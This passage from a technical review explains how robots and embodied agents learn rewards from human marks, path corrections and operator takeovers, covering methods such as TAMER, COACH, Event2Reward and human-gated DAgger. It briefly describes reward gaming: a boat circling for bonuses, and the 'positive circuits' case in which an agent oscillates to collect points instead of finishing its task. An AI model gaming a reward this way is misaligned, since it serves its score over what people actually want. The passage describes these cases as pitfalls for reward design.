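In the mug recording, an annotator might mark the turn at step 4 and the spill at step 7 as errors, and the delivery at step 10 as progress. The model would learn that step 3 was better than step 5, that step 6 was better than step 8, and that step 10 was better than step 9. It would also learn to score steps 5 and 6 about the same. No pair directly compares delivering a partly spilled mug with still holding a full one at step 3, because both error and progress marks lie between those moments.

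The marks also don't measure how large an improvement was. The utility gap across an event can grow large if annotators mark that kind of event as positive nearly every time, but the penalty on unmarked pairs shrinks the gap if they often leave similar events unmarked. An obvious but minor success can therefore earn more reward than an important step that people often overlook.

The team also created artificial mistakes in about a third of the episodes by swapping in an instruction or a reply from another episode, so that the agent's behaviour no longer fitted the request.

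### Why the team compared moments within an episode

People can usually tell whether things have improved between two moments in one episode, because both moments share the same room and often the same instruction. Separate episodes are harder to compare, since one playhouse recording might show the agent counting chairs and another might show it stacking blocks. The team could have asked people to act out the same situation twice, but a robot's surroundings are hard to reset, and two attempts lasting several minutes soon diverge anyway.

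The team also tried predicting the marks directly. At each step, a network estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. The team then sampled one of the three using these probabilities, giving a reward of 1, −1 or 0 respectively. Agents trained on this reward did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than agents trained on utilities.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the timing of the clicks is a likely cause. Annotators clicked about once every 21 seconds, and the direct model had to predict the exact step of each click. A prediction one step early was wrong at both steps. Comparing two moments is less sensitive to small timing errors. If one moment is five seconds before an event and the other is five seconds after, a click half a second late still falls between them. The random draw also adds noise to the reward, whereas the utility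 model's output is the same each time.

### Rewarding the change in utility

During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is

reward = U(next moment) − U(current moment).

If picking up the duck raises the utility from 0.2 to 1.0, the agent earns 0.8. If it then drops the duck and the utility returns to 0.2, it loses 0.8. Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one. The agent therefore can't build up a high total by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, whereas the CoastRunners boat could by circling for bonuses. But this works only if the reward model lowers the utility when the duck falls.

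Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people could supervise live, so the team replayed recorded human instructions. The simulator restored the room as it was at the start of a recorded episode and repeated the person's words and movements step by step, while the agent acted freely. Throughout this stage, the agent also continued to learn by behavioural cloning from games between two people.

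A replayed person can't answer the agent's questions or react to what it does, so the team also trained agents with a second agent that imitated people giving instructions. These agents did about as well as the others in live play, but worse on difficult test scenarios.

### Results in the playhouse

The simplest tests used scripted instructions, such as putting one object next to another, and a program checked the result. On that task, cloning alone had stopped improving the agent, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. The new agent did better than the cloned one on all six scripted tests. It also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters.

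For a more realistic test, the team took 162 scenarios from episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, and people judged the results. The agent trained on marks again did significantly better than the cloned agent. An agent trained on the programs' scores for the six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly in the scenarios. This is good evidence that learning a reward from people is worth the extra work when instructions vary this much.

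In live sessions, people judged 89 per cent of the agent's interactions successful. The paper gives this as 93 per cent of the human success rate in some places and 92 per cent in others, which implies that human players succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. The agent also finished its tasks faster than the cloned agent. Across the tests, it improved more at moving around and handling objects than at answering questions.

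The team then tested whether repeating the process would help, using only requests to build a tower. People played 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, annotators marked them, and the team trained a reward model and a new agent. They repeated this with another 66,000 episodes played with the new agent, training on both sets. Each round produced a better agent, and the second round's agent scored higher than people on the tower tests. But the second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first, so it's unclear how much of the second improvement came from marking the new agent's behaviour and how much from having more marks.

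### When a necessary step looks like a mistake

The team acknowledged that agents could become short-sighted because people prefer to make easy, short-term judgements, especially as every mark counts equally. An agent may avoid an action that annotators have often marked as a setback, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

Suppose the agent has built a tower on a block that is too small, and has to take it apart and start again. Annotators have usually marked knocking over towers as an error, so dismantling this one lowers the utility by 0.8. Rebuilding it properly raises the utility by 1.2. The agent gains 0.4 overall, but reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less. The team used a *discount factor* of 0.96, which means a reward k steps away counts for only 0.96^k of its value. The later gain outweighs the loss only if it comes within nine steps.

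An annotator who knows how the recording ends could mark the dismantling as progress, because it brought the agent closer to its goal. The method depends on annotators noticing this. The team suggested modelling judgements over longer interactions instead, but this would give the agent feedback less often.

Another limit is that the reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have marked. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's behaviour and may lead it into situations where the utilities are little more than guesses. As with DAgger, people then have to review the agent's new behaviour. In the tower experiment, this meant reviewing tens of thousands of further episodes for a single kind of task.

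### Marks as rewards, values or advantages

In earlier research, people usually gave marks live, and the agent treated each mark as a number. Researchers disagreed about what that number measured.

| Interpretation | What the mark measures | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points earned at this step | Tries to collect the highest total over time |
| Value | How good the action is, including its consequences | Takes the action with the highest predicted mark |
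| Advantage | How much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour | Takes the action more or less often |
| Comparison of moments | Whether the situation has improved | Tries to raise the utility |

Treating marks as rewards can lead an agent to avoid finishing its task. Suppose a person gives the robot arm 1 point for each movement towards the shelf and takes away half a point for each movement back, and the episode ends when the mug arrives. The arm can keep gaining half a point per round trip by moving back and forth, but it gains no more points once it delivers the mug. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the *positive circuits* problem and attribute it to people's tendency to give more positive marks than negative ones.

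They found that short-sighted learning helped in tasks that end at a goal. Letting the task continue after each success also helped, because reaching the goal no longer cut off future rewards. Agents could then learn successfully while taking distant rewards into account. But problems returned when agents updated their estimates mainly for nearby situations, as many learning methods do.

There is also evidence that people mean their marks as comments on individual actions rather than as rewards for the learner to maximise. In two experiments with virtual animals, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* found that the first interpretation fitted people's feedback better.

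TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats marks as values. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) trained an agent to predict the mark a person would give each action and to take the action with the highest predicted mark. The agent doesn't add up future marks, on the assumption that the person has already considered the consequences. If turning towards the laptop is likely to end in a spill, the person marks the turn as bad, and the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. The method's weakness is that the agent can't account for later consequences that the person overlooked when marking.

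In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people can praise or criticize the same action depending on what the agent did before. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, some people saw the dog walk straight across those squares, some saw it take a safe detour, and others saw it take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog cross the squares gave the first step of the detour an average of about 10, while those who had already seen the detour gave it −18 and those who had seen the best route gave it −11.

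The researchers therefore treated a mark as an estimate of the *advantage*,

advantage = Q − V,

where Q is the total reward to expect after the action and V is the total to expect from the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the arm turns over the laptop and retreats at once, which is worth 9 points. If it usually spills the coffee and scores −13, the advantage of retreating is 22. Once it has learned to go round the laptop for 10 points, the advantage of the same retreat is −1. A person who first praises the retreat and later criticises it is being consistent.

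Their method is called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) and is unrelated to the COACH in which people say "more" or "less". It replaces the advantage in a standard reinforcement learning formula with the mark, so a positive mark makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant converges if every mark equals the true advantage, but people rarely give such exact numbers. In a neural-network version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the marks are only −1, 0 or 1, so they show the direction of the change but not its size.

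People take time to react, so MacGlashan and colleagues assigned each live mark to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier. The 2019 version used a delay of just over a second.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two that combined simpler skills. In one test, they praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later praised it once. Under TAMER, that single instance of praise lowered the predicted score for staying still, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. One of the researchers did all the training, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often other trainers would encounter it.

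These findings also matter for stored marks. If people praise an action because it is better than the agent's usual behaviour, the stored mark becomes misleading once the agent improves. The playhouse method partly avoids this because its annotators judged whether the situation had improved since an earlier moment in the same episode, though their standards could still rise as they watched better agents.

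### Progress models for robots

Today's robot reward models often learn from labels that take much less work to produce. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach that treats time as progress, so a moment 30 per cent of the way through a successful demonstration gets a score of 0.3. But a robot may spend a long time lining up a plug without getting much closer to finishing, and a dropped cup is a step backwards even though the time-based score keeps rising. Human marks can correct the model in these places.

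For *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled stretches of recordings as progressing, regressing or stagnant. In a test with five annotators, each could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they marked the boundaries between subtasks. A model trained on these labels scored the rest of the data, adding up the small gains and losses to estimate progress throughout each recording.

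Mao and colleagues used this progress to decide how much the policy should imitate each stretch of behaviour, without trial-and-error reinforcement learning. A stretch with an average gain in progress gets a weight of one half, one at least two standard deviations above average gets 1, and one at least two below gets 0. For example, if the average gain is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, a stretch that gains 0.04 gets a weight of 1 and a stretch with no gain gets 0.

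On a long towel-folding task, the weighted policy succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for behavioural cloning trained on the same 972 recordings. An earlier method that relied on subtask boundaries reached 78.5 per cent. Replacing its reward model with ARM's, while keeping the earlier data weighting, raised this to 92.3 per cent. The new labels probably account for part of that gain, but the reward model's design also changed. The method is simpler than reinforcement learning because the robot doesn't need to practise, but it can only choose among behaviour already recorded.

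Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, come closest to the playhouse method. Their annotators mark where a robot stalls, loses progress or recovers, and link each such event to an earlier moment for comparison. They don't have to estimate how much progress the robot lost. If it drops a cup and picks it up again, the model only has to score the moments in between lower than those before the drop and after the recovery. The penalty at each moment in between is

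penalty = max(0, p − lower reference score + margin)²,

where p is the predicted progress. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 before the drop, 0.55 after the recovery and 0.58 while the cup is on the table, and the margin is 0.05. The penalty is (0.58 − 0.55 + 0.05)² = 0.0064, and it disappears once the prediction for the cup on the table falls to 0.50.

These comparisons show which moments should score higher, but they don't set a scale. When Nie and colleagues continued training a model on comparisons alone, its predictions varied by only 0.002 on average within a recording, which made them almost useless as a reward. Combining the comparisons with time-based labels from successful recordings increased this range to 0.51. The model still put only 54 per cent of the tested moments of lost progress in the right order, up from 42 per cent with time-based labels alone.

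Even so, the comparisons helped robots learn. On four simulated tasks, success averaged over all of training was 36.7 per cent with the comparisons and 19.6 per cent without them. Replacing them with preferences between whole recordings, drawn from the same pool of extra recordings, gave 19.4 per cent. This supports the playhouse team's decision to compare moments within an episode. (Other methods build preferences from the moments before a person takes control of the robot.) However, a model trained with whole-recording preferences can still detect setbacks. *Robometer* (2026), which combines such preferences with time-based labels, shows examples in which predicted progress falls sharply after a robot drops or spills something.

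Event2Reward also uses its predictions more cautiously than the playhouse method did. The robot still receives a reward for completing the task, and the progress model adds

γ × p(next moment) − p(current moment),

where γ is the discount factor. If the score is set to zero at the end of the task, these additions sum to a fixed amount that depends only on the starting score. In theory, errors in the progress model can therefore slow learning down, but can't change which policy is best. The playhouse agents had no such safeguard during reinforcement learning, because the utilities supplied their entire reward.

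After 30 minutes of training on real robots, policies using Event2Reward succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts at three insertion tasks, compared with 38 per cent using Robometer and 23 per cent with only the reward for completing the task. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90, 82 and 67 per cent. Each result comes from three training runs per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

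For each new task, people spent only about a minute marking five flawed recordings. But the model had already trained on some 20,000 hours of video and on marked recordings from many other robots. The marks on other robots' recordings seem to have helped little on one set of ten simulated tasks, where skipping that training stage lowered success only from 72 to 70 per cent.

Nie and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, annotate the recordings independently. It agreed with the human annotator about the main type of event in 88 per cent of 8,146 recordings from one source. Models did much worse at finding the decisive error in the software recordings, but choosing the exact step is harder than naming the main type of event.

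Some methods don't need marks on individual moments. In *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), people only accept or reject a whole recording or its opening part, and a model estimates which steps were to blame. The model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to get the probability that nothing unacceptable has happened so far. If nine steps of the mug recording have a factor of 0.99 and the spill has 0.1, the result is about 0.09, with most of the blame on the spill. The method assumes that later actions can't undo a violation, which is true of spilled coffee but not of a wrong turn the agent can reverse.

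In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues had a language model check each piece of coding agents' work for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. They needed these labels because only 4 per cent of the pieces had a record of how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. The resulting reward model helped choose the best of several attempts. But the labels cover a whole piece of work, so they don't show which step the agent got wrong.

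## Inferring what a person wants from a corrected robot path

If an annotator redraws a robot arm's path so that the mug it carries goes around a laptop, behavioural cloning trains the arm to reproduce that path, which helps little once the laptop is moved. Engineers can instead treat the new path as evidence of what the annotator cares about. If the arm learns to keep away from laptops, it can plan a path around one wherever it is.

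To do this, engineers describe each path by a few numbers called *features*, such as its length and the time it spends over a laptop. The path's score is

score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

A feature with a negative weight lowers a path's score. A planning program then looks for the path with the highest score. People can rarely state their weights as numbers, so the robot has to estimate them from corrections.

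### Improving a proposed path

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught a two-armed Baxter robot to move groceries at a checkout.

1. The planner generates many paths for a task and ranks them by their current scores.
2. The person accepts the top path or supplies a better one. They can click on the first path in the list that beats it, or take hold of the arm and move one point of the path.
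3. The program adds the features of the better path to the weights and subtracts those of the rejected path.

Researchers call this *coactive learning*. The person's path has to be better than the robot's, but it doesn't have to be ideal. Suppose each correction closes, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposed path's score and the best possible score. The robot's average shortfall over T rounds is then at most proportional to 1/(α√T), so quadrupling the number of corrections halves the bound. Corrections that close less of the gap add another term to the bound. If people keep giving bad corrections, that term doesn't shrink, and the bound no longer guarantees that the robot will learn what they want.

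Jain and colleagues described objects by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, liquid and electronic, with a separate weight for each pair of properties. Correcting how the robot carries a mug of coffee near a laptop also changes how it carries a glass of water past a phone. But their example labels a laptop as both electronic and fragile, so the same correction would also make the robot more careful about carrying liquids over other fragile objects, such as a glass table.

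Jain and colleagues used an expert's ratings of 1,300 paths for 16 checkout tasks to measure how good each method's top-ranked path was. On a scale where 1 is the best possible, coactive learning averaged 0.89 over 20 rounds of corrections. A planner with hand-written preferences scored 0.57, and a method that treated every correction as the ideal path scored 0.45. They attribute the last score to the contradictions that build up when a program treats a series of partial improvements as perfect examples.

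Five people then trained the real robot on ten tasks. They needed about three clicks, two corrections by hand and five and a half minutes per task. They relied more on hand corrections in the harder tasks, where moving the arm let them fix a faulty point exactly.

### Learning from a push on a moving arm

Robots that work near people usually give way when someone pushes them, then return to their planned path. A person who wants a robot to carry a mug lower therefore has to keep pushing until the task ends. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treated the push as a sign that the weights in the robot's objective were wrong. The robot updated those weights and replanned the rest of its path while still moving.

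A push happens at one moment, so the program first has to estimate the whole path the person had in mind. The same problem arises when an annotator drags a single point of a recorded path. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018) describes how to estimate the path by finding the smallest change that makes it pass through the corrected point while keeping its start and goal. The paper also shows that the result depends on how engineers measure the size of a change.

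Suppose the mug is over the laptop at steps 5, 6 and 7, and moving it 15 centimetres sideways would clear the laptop. The annotator drags step 6 sideways by 24 centimetres. If the program measures only how far each point moves, the smallest change is to move step 6 alone. The path then has a sudden spike, and the mug is still over the laptop at steps 5 and 7. If the program instead measures changes in the movement from each step to the next, the shift shrinks gradually on either side of step 6. Step 5 moves by 20 centimetres and step 7 by 18, so all three steps clear the laptop. The second method removes three times as much time over the laptop, so the robot learns correspondingly more from the same drag.

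Once the program has a complete corrected path, it applies the rule

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of corrected path − features of original path).

These weights maximise how much higher the corrected path scores than the original, minus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. The penalty is the squared change in the weights divided by twice the step size. Jain and colleagues use the same rule with a step size of 1.

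In the mug example, suppose the robot starts out caring only about path length, and the step size is 0.5.

| | Path length | Time over laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Original path | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Corrected path | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Difference | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Old weights | −1 | 0 |
| Change in weights | +0.1 | −0.25 |
| New weights | −0.9 | −0.25 |

With the new weights, the original path scores −1.05 and the corrected one about −1.11, so the robot would still choose the original. A second identical correction brings the weights to −0.8 and −0.5, and the corrected path then scores higher, at −1.01 against −1.10. A small step size limits the effect of a single clumsy push, but people may have to repeat their corrections. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation with a cup and a laptop in which the robot avoided the laptop by itself after four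 corrections. A robot that bent its path after each push without learning any weights needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. They had to keep the cup upright in one task, close to the table in another and away from a laptop in the third. People used less force and spent less time touching the learning arm than an arm that returned to its old path, and the learning arm did the tasks better. Their ratings of how well the arm understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. They did not find the learning arm more predictable, and one person said that a hard enough push seemed to put it into another mode.

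Corrections in these tasks were easier to interpret than most real corrections. The researchers showed people the desired path beforehand, and the robot had only one unknown weight to learn in each task, so it never had to infer which aspect of its behaviour a push was meant to change.

### When a correction changes too much

The person with the mug cared only about the laptop, but the correction also moved the weight on path length from −1 to −0.9. Every path round the laptop is longer than the one over it, so the rule treats the extra length as something the person wanted. Researchers call this *unintended learning*. After two corrections, the robot will travel up to 0.625 units further to spend one less unit of time over a laptop, whereas the limit would be 0.5 if the weight on length had stayed at −1. Ten such corrections, perhaps in different rooms, would bring the weight on length to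 zero, and length would no longer affect which path the robot chooses.

Losey and colleagues kept the weight on path length fixed in their simulations, which would solve this example. But a person who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it by accident, and the robot can't keep either weight fixed because it has to learn about both height and tilt. In 2018 the team therefore proposed updating only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most. In the mug example, the correction changed the time over the laptop by 0.5 and the path length by 0.2, so the robot updates only the weight on time over the laptop, and the new weights are −1 and −0.25.

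Which weight the robot updates depends on the units used for each feature. If engineers measured path length on a scale ten times finer, its value would change by 2 and the robot would update the wrong weight. Losey and colleagues scaled their features to be equally sensitive, which is harder to do with dozens of features.

Twelve people tried both versions of the rule on a real robot arm. In one task the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table compares updating one feature at a time with updating all of them at once.

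| What the robot learned | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights overall | No clear difference | Better |
| Cup angle | Better | Better |
| Height above the table | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The method worked better when two things were wrong with the path than when only one was, the opposite of what we might expect. When only the height needed correcting, it kept the angle right but left the height less accurate. The two versions produced similar movements during the tasks, and people spent about as much time and force on each. The method mainly improved what the robot had learned by the end. People said they had to undo fewer things the robot had wrongly learned, though they knew which version they were using.

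The size of a correction can also mislead the robot. Someone who drags the path twice as far from the laptop may not dislike the first path twice as much, but the rule makes a larger change. In simulations for *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), such a method converged on the wrong weights, possibly because it handled large corrections poorly when the path was already nearly right. The paper's alternative uses only the direction of each correction, much like the "more" and "less" advice for speeds and angles.

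Some corrections make sense only together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) gives the example of a robot holding a bag between two arms near a hat that it should avoid. A person can push only one arm at a time, and moving the first arm away from the hat brings it closer to the second. A robot that interprets this push alone learns that the person wants the bag squeezed. Waiting for the final path doesn't fully solve the problem, because some parts of it keep the right distance from the hat and other parts hold the bag correctly, but no part may do both. The robot therefore has to consider the pushes as a series. (The timing of each push can provide evidence too.)

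People can also say what they want to change. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people watch one path and give a short instruction such as "move farther from the stove". The program learns to score a hypothetical path improved in that way above the original. It also learns to score it above the paths that other instructions would have produced, because the person chose to mention distance when they could have mentioned speed or height. In a study with a real robot, people rated the results 23.9 per cent higher on average than those of a method in which they chose between two paths, and the language method was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. The study did not compare verbal instructions with physical pushes. The program must first be trained on pairs of paths with descriptions of how they differ, so it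 may respond wrongly to instructions about anything those descriptions left out.

### Corrections as preference pairs

A corrected path and its original also form a preference pair, which engineers can use to train a reward model. With the old weights of −1 and 0, the original mug path scores −1.0 and the corrected one −1.2. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a 45 per cent probability that the person prefers the correction. Training on the pair raises this probability.

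For a score built from weighted features, a training step on this pair changes the weights in the same direction as the feature-difference rule, but multiplies the change by the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer, here 0.55. The changes therefore shrink as the model's scores come to match the person's choice, whereas the simpler rule changes the weights by the same amount every time. The weight on path length still changes, however, because the pair doesn't show which difference mattered.

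*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) replaces the weighted features with neural networks that learn the score from the robot's situation. To get more from each correction, the program slightly alters the person's path and trains the networks to score the person's version above the altered ones. A planner then finds a high-scoring path, so the robot doesn't have to practise by trial and error. Mehta and Losey use the same approach for full demonstrations and rankings, and people in their user study preferred it to other methods of learning from several kinds of feedback.

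This method requires more of the person than Jain's coactive learning does, because it assumes that the correction is better than every nearby path as well as the original. If an annotator drags the mug's path just clear of the laptop, a path two centimetres further out might be safer, but the program would learn to score that path lower.

Metz and colleagues also used their simulated corrections as preference pairs. Each pair contained a stretch of a learning agent's behaviour and an expert program's better version. In the walking simulations, reward models trained on corrections or demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those trained on ratings, comparisons or descriptions. The researchers attribute this to the expert programs, whose behaviour reflects the true reward only indirectly. The expert also redid the whole stretch, so a reward model could learn to favour any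 habit that distinguished the expert from the agent. A person who changes only the faulty part of a path would introduce fewer such differences.

Across the feedback types, how closely the reward model matched the true reward was only weakly related to how well agents performed. Adding moderate errors to the corrections even helped in some cases, perhaps because this kept the model from relying too much on pairs that were almost equally good.

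Corrections gave the worst results of five feedback types in an early trial with a simulated running robot, in which the reward model learned from single steps. Combining any two of the other types worked better than using either alone. The trial covered one environment with four training runs, so it is weak evidence against corrections in general, but it suggests that their value depends heavily on how engineers turn them into a reward.

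### Caring about something the robot can't represent

All the methods that use fixed features assume the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from a sleeping cat, but the robot has features only for path length and laptops. The push makes the path longer, so the robot learns to penalize length less and doesn't learn to avoid the cat. Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't help, because no combination of the two weights can represent what the person wants.

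*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes a way to detect such cases. A person who wanted the change that the robot observed in its features would probably have produced it with little effort, so the robot compares the push with the easiest push that would have had the same effect on those features. If a light tap would have lengthened the path as much as the person's hard shove, the person probably meant something else, and the robot should learn less from the shove. For example, if its confidence is 0.2, the robot might reduce a weight change of 0.1 to 0.02. In a user study, this approach reduced unintended learning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the idea to full demonstrations.

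Low confidence can keep the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't give the robot any information about the cat. A clumsy push made because of a laptop may also lower confidence, since it too would use more force than necessary. A robot that ignores both kinds of push would miss some useful corrections.

The method would also need changing for recorded behaviour. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), a study with 60 people, a key assumption of earlier research on corrections is that people trade precision against physical effort. Dragging a path with a mouse takes almost no effort, however large the drag, so a change larger than a goal requires is weaker evidence that the annotator had a different goal. Asking the annotator for a reason would probably be more reliable.

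Once the robot has detected a gap, a person can teach it the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) uses *feature traces*, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the problem is severe to one where it is absent. To teach the robot about the cat, someone might start with the arm directly above it and move outwards in several directions. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls along every trace, and the robot adds it to its list. This took less data than learning the whole reward with one network and worked better in new situations. The person has to know which feature is missing and be able to show it by moving the arm.

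### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a careful feature trace can be ambiguous, because moving the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup beside the laptop and closer to the table's edge. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes keeping the robot's path fixed and letting the person move the objects. The person watches the movement in a virtual scene and rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable.

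The feature-difference rule shows why this could help. If someone moves the laptop out of the mug's way, the path length stays at 1.0 and the time over the laptop falls from 0.6 to 0. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on time over the laptop changes from 0 to −0.3, while the weight on length stays at −1 because the path length didn't change.

Ngui and colleagues used such edits to learn new features, building on the traces that Bobu and colleagues introduced. In their main test, a cup stood beside a laptop and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the traces moved the arm, every network learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, and none learned which object mattered. When the traces moved the laptop away from the cup, one network, which received the arm's position relative to each object as an input, learned a feature close to the correct one. Networks that had to work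 out these relations marked too large an area as dangerous, and the original method of Bobu and colleagues couldn't connect the danger with the laptop.

The more flexible networks did better on a different problem, where the arm had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The researchers gave them ordinary traces of the arm carrying an open cup, and traces marked "no preference" of it carrying a closed one. These networks learned almost perfectly that the laptop didn't matter when the cup was closed, but no design was best at both tasks.

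A person can also edit the scene to express wishes that have nothing to do with the arm's path and that correcting its movement couldn't convey. For example, if a cup and a laptop are on the table, the person can move one of them to show that they belong further apart.

The researchers made all the traces themselves and entered the objects' properties by hand, so it is unclear whether other people would find scene editing natural or do it consistently. Moving the laptop also doesn't show how long a detour the person would accept to avoid it. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could stop editing as soon as the path becomes acceptable, which would give some evidence of this trade-off, but they haven't tested this. An annotator would need a virtual copy of the scene to edit, which an ordinary video of a robot doesn't provide.

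## Taking over or rewinding a robot when it errs

Most robotics teams collect corrections live, because they can rarely restore a real scene to test a correction made afterwards. An operator watches the robot, takes control when it errs and continues the task, so the recording contains both a better action and its result.

Taking control may also avoid the labelling errors that Laskey's students made. *HG-DAgger* warns that people who label actions without full control probably do worse because they perceive a lag between their commands and the machine's movements.

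### Human-gated DAgger

Many current takeover methods build on *HG-DAgger*, in which a person decides when to correct the robot. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to teach a two-armed robot to fold clothes. The robot's policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

1. Engineers train a first policy by behavioural cloning on demonstrations.
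2. The robot performs the task with this policy while an operator watches.
3. When the robot gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor position, the operator takes over completely.
4. The operator brings the robot back to a position from which it can carry on, then returns control to the policy.
5. Engineers add the steps that the operator controlled to the training data, and leave out the policy's own steps.
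6. They train the policy on the enlarged collection and repeat the process from step 2.

At every moment the robot carries out

action = g × operator's action + (1 − g) × policy's action,

where g, the *gate*, is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise.

An operator who takes over at step 5 of the mug task supplies actions only from there until they return control, unlike the expert in the original DAgger, who labels all the situations the policy reaches. This saves work on steps that were fine, but DAgger's error bound no longer applies directly because it assumes labels for all those situations.

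Kelly and colleagues' *HG-DAgger* did better than both DAgger and behavioural cloning in tests on simulated and real driving. It also learns a limit on the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the trained policy will be unsafe. Su and colleagues use a simpler indicator, the rate of takeovers. Operators intervene less often as the policy improves, so this rate suggests whether more corrections would be worthwhile.

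Corrections usually make up a small share of the data, so some teams give them extra weight. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexHiL*, multiply each step's influence on training by

weight = desired share ÷ actual share,

and set the desired share of corrections to one half. If corrections make up 10 per cent of the steps, each one counts five times and every other step counts about 0.56 times. The robot, which has a hand with several fingers, learned to pull out a tissue and to pick up a soft toy. After three rounds of corrections, its success rates on the two tasks were 20 and 30 per cent higher than with the same amount of ordinary demonstration data.

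### What live correction costs

An operator has to pay attention even while the robot is doing well, and every attempt occupies a robot. *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured data collection time on a task in which a robot arm sorted pens and toys into drawers. Human-gated DAgger took 413 milliseconds per recorded frame, while the paper's alternative took 73. For a round of 12,000 frames, that is about 83 minutes with human-gated DAgger and 15 with the alternative.

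A person can also collect corrective data without a robot, by doing the task with a handheld gripper that has a camera attached. The current policy predicts what it would do from the same images, and when its predictions differ too much from the person's movements, the person records a new demonstration from that point. The resulting policy scored about five points higher than human-gated DAgger on a 100-point progress scale. This is weak evidence about which data are better, because the comparison covered one task with ten trials per policy and the two methods also trained differently. The evidence that the method saves time is stronger. However, the gripper goes only where a person moves it, so the demonstrations may never cover the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to.

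A takeover also usually starts after the mistake. The operators in *DexHiL* step in when failure is imminent, which in the mug example might be step 6, with the arm already above the laptop. The correction then teaches the arm to back away from the laptop, but it adds no example of what to do at step 4. The retrained arm might make the same wrong turn and then retreat. (Engineers can also change the weight of the steps just before a takeover.)

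### Recovering first, then correcting

*RaC* (2025) gives operators two rules for taking over. Each time they recover from a mistake, they must also demonstrate the part of the task that went wrong. The attempt then ends as soon as the takeover is over.

In the mug example, the operator might take control at step 6, move the arm back to roughly where it was at step 3, and then carry the mug around the laptop. This gives the policy one example of recovering from the error and another of avoiding it. An operator without these rules might continue from above the laptop and reach the shelf, which would complete the task but not show the policy the better route.

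Ending the attempt there saves the operator's time for the part of the task the policy currently gets wrong. *RaC* trains on the steps the operator controlled and on complete attempts in which nobody intervened. The complete attempts don't count towards the human data collection budget.

### Returning to the moment before the mistake

Software can also rewind the robot. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined this with human-gated DAgger on a robot with two arms and two 20-joint hands.

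1. The software stores the robot's positions from the last five seconds.
2. When the operator expects a failure, they choose a moment from those five seconds, and the robot moves back to its position at that moment.
3. A display shows the operator's hand beside the robot's, so that the operator can match its pose.
4. The operator takes control. Over the next two seconds, the fingers shift gradually from the policy's last command to the operator's commands.
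5. The operator finishes the task.

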